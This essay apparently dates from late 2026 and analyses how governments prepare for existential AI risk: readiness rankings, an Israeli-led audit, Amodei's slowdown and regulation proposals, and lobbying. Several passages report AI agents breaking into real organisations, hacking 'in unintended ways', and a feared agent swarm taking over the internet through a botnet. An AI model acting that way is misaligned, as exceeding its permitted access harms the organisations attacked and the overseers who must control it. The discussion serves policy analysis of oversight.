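Governments that want to show they are prepared for AI often cite an international ranking. The two best known are the Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, and the Global AI Index, from the news company Tortoise Media.

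Oxford Insights averages three scores, for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The government score gives some credit for ethical principles and data protection, but the index as a whole measures how well placed a government is to use AI in public services. Tortoise measures a country's capacity to develop and use AI. Its measures include the number of models a country has produced, the number of LinkedIn users who claim AI skills, and the popularity of its projects on code-sharing sites. Both indices use World Bank data on internet access and electricity, and a list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

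| Country | Oxford Insights score, 2024 | Tortoise overall rank, 2024 | Tortoise rank for government strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87.03 | 1 | 2 |
| Singapore | 84.25 | 3 | 10 |
| Britain | 78.88 | 4 | 7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 75.66 | 20 | 23 |
| Israel | 74.52 | 9 | 32 |
| Saudi Arabia | 72.36 | 14 | 1 |

Tortoise ranked Saudi Arabia first in the world for government strategy and Britain seventh, in a year when Britain was testing unreleased frontier models and Saudi Arabia was not known to be doing anything similar. The ranking reflects what Tortoise set out to measure, which was ambition and investment. "Readiness" here does not mean readiness for something going wrong. A country could move up either table by buying a supercomputer, without making its people any safer from a system that escaped its developer.

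The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, but it grades companies rather than governments.

### How Israel rose in the rankings by mistake

The Nagel committee's 2025 plan proposed a NIS 25 billion effort to make Israel a leader in AI. The committee wanted Israel to reach the top five in Tortoise's ranking and climb about ten places in the Oxford index. In November 2025, two researchers at INSS examined the rankings and found that Israel had already met the Oxford target before the committee finished its work.

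The INSS researchers calculate that Israel's apparent improvement in the Oxford Insights index and a similar one from Stanford in 2024 came entirely from an error. Both organisations had treated the innovation and justice ministries' December 2023 paper on AI regulation and ethics as a formally adopted national policy, but the government had not adopted it. Tortoise did not make the same mistake.

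They do not say how many points the error was worth, but even a small error could change Israel's rank. The Oxford total is a plain average of three scores, so nine undeserved points for government would add three to the total. Without three of its 74.52 points, Israel would rank below Saudi Arabia.

The State Comptroller reported in November 2024 that Israel's place in the Oxford index had fallen between 2019 and 2024, while INSS saw a clear rise in 2024. The Comptroller's report probably came too early to include the new ranking. The rise was spurious anyway, so the Comptroller's account is the better guide.

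INSS's researchers seem to overstate their criticism that Tortoise ignores a country's size, so that Israel is bound to slip. The 2024 table includes a separate ranking for intensity, which is roughly AI activity relative to size, and Israel came second in it. The researchers are right, though, in their main objection that a government can raise its position by publishing documents it never carries out. Besides wasting effort, this incentive discourages preparation for existential risk, because a minister rewarded for climbing these tables gains nothing by funding a team to look for dangerous behaviour in foreign models.

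### The audit of 12 countries

Between May 2024 and December 2025, the Israeli Comptroller's office led the EUROSAI audit, which also covered Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. The audit examined preparedness "for the implementation of artificial intelligence" in government (State Comptroller of Israel, 2026), not preparedness for existential risk.

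The participating offices voted to examine nine topics: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, information security, digital maturity, government projects, human capital and language processing. More than 92 questions covered these topics. Some of the topics concern safety in the everyday sense, and the auditors criticised weak rules against data leaks. None of the nine is about dangerous models, loss of control or what to do in an AI emergency.

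The same emphasis appears in how governments judge their own AI projects. Of the six that told EUROSAI which indicators they used, five measured productivity or the efficient use of resources, and one measured security. The percentages in the audit look more exact than they are, because six is a very small sample and not all the audit offices could answer every question.

The Israeli part was based on a much larger survey, covering 70 public bodies. According to The Jerusalem Post, management in 77% of them considered adopting AI very important, but only 18% had a defined policy for it and 58% had no dedicated budget. Most of their 144 AI projects were still in development or trials. The auditors described an "innovation paradox", in which a high-tech country cannot get technology into its own government offices.

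The survey found that 86% of the bodies had no AI systems that make decisions by themselves. A ministry trying to modernise could see this as a delay, but a person worried about loss of control might find it reassuring, because software would already be making fewer decisions if a system malfunctioned or was hostile. Israel plans to adopt such systems quickly, and the audit's recommendations would support this with training, money and easier procurement. They would also make adoption more careful, since the auditors want clear responsibility and better security first.

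### Where the claim holds, and for which years

Miotti's complaint was nearly true of legislators until 2025. When his campaign began in December 2024, lgonza writes, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The complaint is much less true of late 2026, and Miotti seems to agree. In September he wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that an engineer's resignation from Anthropic, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, had alerted lawmakers "the world over" to the danger. That is an exaggeration, since most of the world's legislators have still said nothing, but the letter, the two bills and Burnham's warning all date from that autumn.

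The British government has paid for serious work on existential risk from AI since 2023, so the complaint that governments neglect the problem has never been fair to it. The complaint is half right about the US government. Congress ordered an assessment of extinction risks in 2022 and Biden imposed a reporting duty in 2023, but from January 2025 until the spring of 2026 the federal government showed little interest in the risk of losing control of AI, and its attention since then has mostly been on hacking.

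There is better evidence that governments gave promoting AI priority over studying its dangers, and this holds for the whole period. Every government in the spending table spent far less on finding out whether the most capable models are dangerous than it or investors put into promoting AI. The broader complaint also holds for Israel's published civilian policy from 2018, when Netanyahu requested a national plan, to late 2026. The exceptions are Netanyahu's speech to the UN and Israel's signatures on two summit texts, none of which came with funding or staff.

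## Why governments hold back, and whether they are right to

Ministers' reasons for putting the promotion of AI ahead of addressing its dangers include foreign rivals, thin evidence and the harm that early rules could do. Their critics blame lobbying, elections and a shortage of expert staff. Ministers had often defended their position by saying that the whole industry opposed strict rules, but this became harder in 2026, when the heads of several leading companies were themselves asking for a slower pace.

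### The companies' calls for a slower pace

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and later more than 1,300. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they were not yet asking anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 29 July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company had helped shape the wording.

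In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and argued for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries then agree on standards and limits before seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

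Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not protect against a model that escaped during research.

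On 30 November, in a second essay, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarise its five principles:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
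- compulsory testing by officials or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block a release, a training run or internal use;
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee;
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors, which an agency could extend;
- safety standards that depend on a model's abilities, with a power to stop companies that fall short.

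A law like this would go well beyond the European and American ones, especially in how it controls training and internal research. Amodei wants it partly because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and it is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. According to Mynavi News, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. But the blogger thezvi complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied to the Anthropic CEO's essay that "Blog posts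 are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

### Competition with rivals

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, gave a plain official reason for not slowing down: "the risk of not being first is high". He added that coming second increases known and unknown risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would help the United States deal with them (Townhall, 2026). His argument holds only if being ahead reduces the danger, slowing down means falling behind, and rivals will not slow down.

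Being ahead in AI reduces some dangers, since the country with the best AI can find the flaws in its own power grid before an enemy does. But a lead doesn't protect a country from a system that its own developers cannot control. Such a system would be just as dangerous in California as in Shanghai, and the leading country would probably build it first. A lead would help only if the country used some of it to slow down and make the system safe. An official who refuses ever to slow down therefore gives up the main safety benefit of being first.

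The second premise largely holds for a single company. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and shows no sign of waiting for Anthropic.

A country has more room to wait. Amodei puts the American companies' lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If they all waited six weeks, once, they would use up between 12% and 23% of it. If a new generation of models arrived twice a year, each brought a wait of 60 to 90 days, and American research stopped during each wait, the United States would lose four to six months a year, and its lead would be gone in one to three years. That estimate is too pessimistic, since companies could keep working with their older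 models, but it shows why Washington would hesitate to adopt the rule without also doing something about China.

Amodei's answer is to hold China back at the same time. He wants strict export controls on chips, a block on Chinese use of data centres abroad, better protection of model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. These measures might preserve the lead, but they would make the last step of his plan harder. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

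Nobody has properly tested whether rivals would slow down. Anthropic itself warned in June that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Olson and Schechner). President Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. But each government can use the other's refusal to justify its own, so the refusals are weak evidence of what either would do if offered a deal under which it could check the other's compliance.

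Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The comparison fits less well for two governments that believe in the danger. In the earlier example of two national projects, the risk of extinction is zero if both stop, while a country that wins the race alone still faces a 10% risk. A government that believed those figures would have to value victory enormously to prefer it to both sides stopping. It would still worry about cheating, but both governments would want a way to check. The competition argument therefore depends heavily on doubt about the danger.

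The argument also proves less than officials sometimes suggest. Even if all three premises are true, they are only reasons not to slow AI development, and most preparation would not slow it. A federal duty to report escaped models within 72 hours would hardly slow American developers in a race with China, and an emergency plan would not slow them at all. Israel has even less reason to rely on the argument, since it has no frontier developer.

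### The sceptics' case

Trump has called fear of AI a hoax, and the EU's technology commissioner has suggested that the industry's warnings may be partly marketing. The most careful sceptics base their case on how technologies spread, not on anyone's motives. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will matter as much as electricity but, like electricity, will spread slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to be at least as slow to hand important decisions to AI, partly because they are liable for mistakes. That would give people time to develop audits, monitoring and fail-safes, as they did for earlier machines.

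Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, rather than to restrict who may develop powerful AI. They argue that a licensing system would leave the technology with a few companies, and a failure or abuse at any of them could then affect everyone. Resilience also works against dangers that a ban would miss because its drafters did not foresee them.

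This is a strong case for most uses of AI, but it has a serious gap because AI companies use their own models and don't need to wait for hospitals to adopt them. Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. If a developer lost control of a model during its own research, its customers' caution would not help. However, the break-ins of July 2026 did limited damage, much as the sceptics would have predicted.

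The sceptics have a stronger case about emergency powers, which governments can easily keep and misuse. Israel declared a state of emergency in May 1948, and the Knesset was still renewing it in the 2020s. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 cited only "undefined national security concerns". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it off.

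That last point is a little unfair to Amodei, who asks for a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The better answer is that governments will use emergency powers in a crisis whether or not anyone has prepared those powers in advance. A legislature that writes them beforehand can add protections that the June order lacked: a time limit, a role for a judge and a duty to publish reasons.

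### Acting without knowing the odds

A government can justify some spending even if it thinks the danger is very unlikely. If the chance of AI killing everyone in Britain this century were 1 in 1,000, and AISI reduced that chance by 1%, it would save an expected 690 lives in a population of about 69 million. British officials value a prevented death at roughly £2 million when they assess road schemes, so the benefit would be about £1.4 billion, enough to fund AISI for about 20 years.

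Both of the first two figures are invented, and a sceptic can fairly object that multiplying an enormous loss by a made-up probability will justify nearly anything. This objection is persuasive against measures that would themselves do serious harm. A long halt to frontier AI would delay the dangers, but it would also delay new medicines, and people would die of diseases those medicines might have cured. A government would need much better evidence to justify a halt. But a testing institute, a reporting law and a named office for AI emergencies are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the true risk is several times lower than assumed. They would also produce some of the evidence that ministers say they lack.

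### The fear of regulating too early

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that regulators still face. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change. The EU has had both problems with its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added most of them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, more than five years after the draft.

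The Trump administration says existing law can deal with most problems. On 5 November its Justice Department announced a task force to organise prosecutions over misuse of AI and to advise on proposals that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation" (Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Prosecution can deter people from fraud and hacking, but it is much less useful against an irreversible loss of control over AI.

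Legislators can partly escape Collingridge's dilemma by making duties conditional. A strict rule could apply only once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as copying itself. If legislators expected progress too soon, the rule would burden almost nobody. Amodei's fifth principle would work this way. The approach still depends on honest testing, so it needs government testers with guaranteed access.

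### Lobbying, and who would gain from rules

In the 2026 congressional elections, AI money went to two networks of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that supported opposing AI policies. This information comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relied partly on the groups' own accounts.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
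|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic and Amodei | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Primary of Alex Bores, architect of New York's AI law | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Bores lost, although his supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. The second network's better overall record means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely withdrew from direct support in the general election. A politician might still avoid AI safety for fear of millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and nobody can count the bills never proposed for that reason.

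But campaign money cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain has strict limits on election spending and still has no law on frontier AI. British ministers have been easier to reach through meetings than through campaign money, and most of the science department's meetings on AI were with industry.

Many people suspect that the companies now asking for regulation would profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow everyone down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Le Pogam argues that strict rules would keep new rivals out, because only the largest companies could afford the lawyers. Days before the employees' letter, other companies signed a statement in favour of open models. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign, though the company said it had never advocated a ban on open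 models.

The suspicion is reasonable, but parts of the plan don't support it. A company looking for protection would usually want one weak federal law to replace stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits for anyone who obeys it. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even when they have followed the rules. His proposals would also cover only companies at or near the frontier, which already have enough lawyers to handle them. Amodei might still make money from the rules, but that wouldn't make a good rule bad, and legislators can reduce the remaining risk by letting a public body choose the evaluators and set the standards.

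### Elections, crowded agendas and too few experts

A minister who prevents a catastrophe gets little credit for it, and may be out of office before anyone could notice. Short terms also make policy unstable. The reporting duty Biden introduced ended with his presidency, and the head of Israel's National AI Directorate had been in the job for barely a year when the country was due to vote.

Voters may not reward action on existential risk even when they dislike AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that in polls before the American elections, people did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) reports that in exit polls, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor. These results can both be right, because the second question included data centres,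 which many people oppose for reasons such as higher electricity bills. A candidate could respond to that anger without mentioning loss of control.

But elections don't explain the differences between governments very well. The governors of California, New York and Illinois also face voters, and they signed the American laws. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, yet researchers consider the country's preparations for AI catastrophes underdeveloped.

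Governments do lack experts, because companies pay far more than civil services. In 2026 even the US National Security Agency had reportedly taken in half a dozen Anthropic engineers to help with offensive cyber operations. A government that borrows experts from an AI developer may find it awkward to regulate that developer. Britain's experience suggests that a determined government can overcome much of the shortage. The United States, though much richer, gave its own testing centre only a small budget. Large countries, at least, lack staff partly because they gave AI risk a low priority.

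Smaller countries have a better excuse for holding back, because they have little power over foreign developers. But most of the others could also take the cheap measures available to Israel. They can also act together, since a company willing to leave one small market might not be willing to leave ten.

### Whether shocks move governments

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with alarming hacking skills, and in July AI agents attacked real organisations. If shocks like these prompt governments to act, their actions before and after should differ visibly. The table compares the main measures.

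| Kind of measure | Before April 2026 | April to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws binding frontier developers | EU, California, New York, South Korea | Illinois |
| Orders against particular models over security | None known | US export controls, for 18 days |
| Use of frontier safety laws | None known | EU requests for information |
| Voluntary promises by companies | Safety frameworks agreed in Seoul | White House Accord |
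| New bodies and money | Testing institutes in Britain and elsewhere | Two US task forces; a British Cabinet committee and a share of £500 million |
| US–China agreements | A pledge on nuclear weapons | An incident channel and regular talks |

Most of the laws came before the shocks. Illinois is the one clear exception, and its legislators must have written most of their law before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. Since the shocks, mainly presidents, prime ministers and officials have acted, through orders, committees and agreements that no court can enforce. This is partly because laws take longer to write, so early December is too soon to conclude that legislatures will not respond.

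The dates alone prove little about causes. Two years earlier, EU legislators had set August as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July, and new leaders often set up new committees. AI was also improving throughout the year, so governments may have been reacting to that trend.

The shocks very probably caused some of these measures, and the better evidence for this is the measures' content. In the White House Accord, companies promised to stop models from hacking "in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had just done. On 3 December officials met the signatories to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December and aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January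 2027. The European Commission's questions in October were also about the break-ins.

A shock doesn't guarantee a suitable response. In 1962 news of the birth defects caused by thalidomide, a sedative, revived an American drug bill that had been stuck in Congress, and it became law within about three months. Its best-known provision required companies to prove that new drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. Legislators in a hurry tend to pass a bill that already exists, so people who want a law about loss of control have good reason to draft it well before the next incident. They also can't count on a useful warning, because humanity might not recover from the first serious loss of control.

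American legislators will soon have another chance to pass AI laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, said AI would be a top priority. Stanton reports that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. She expects the new majority to focus on national security and on AI that can hack banks and governments, and she sees some hope for a privacy law.
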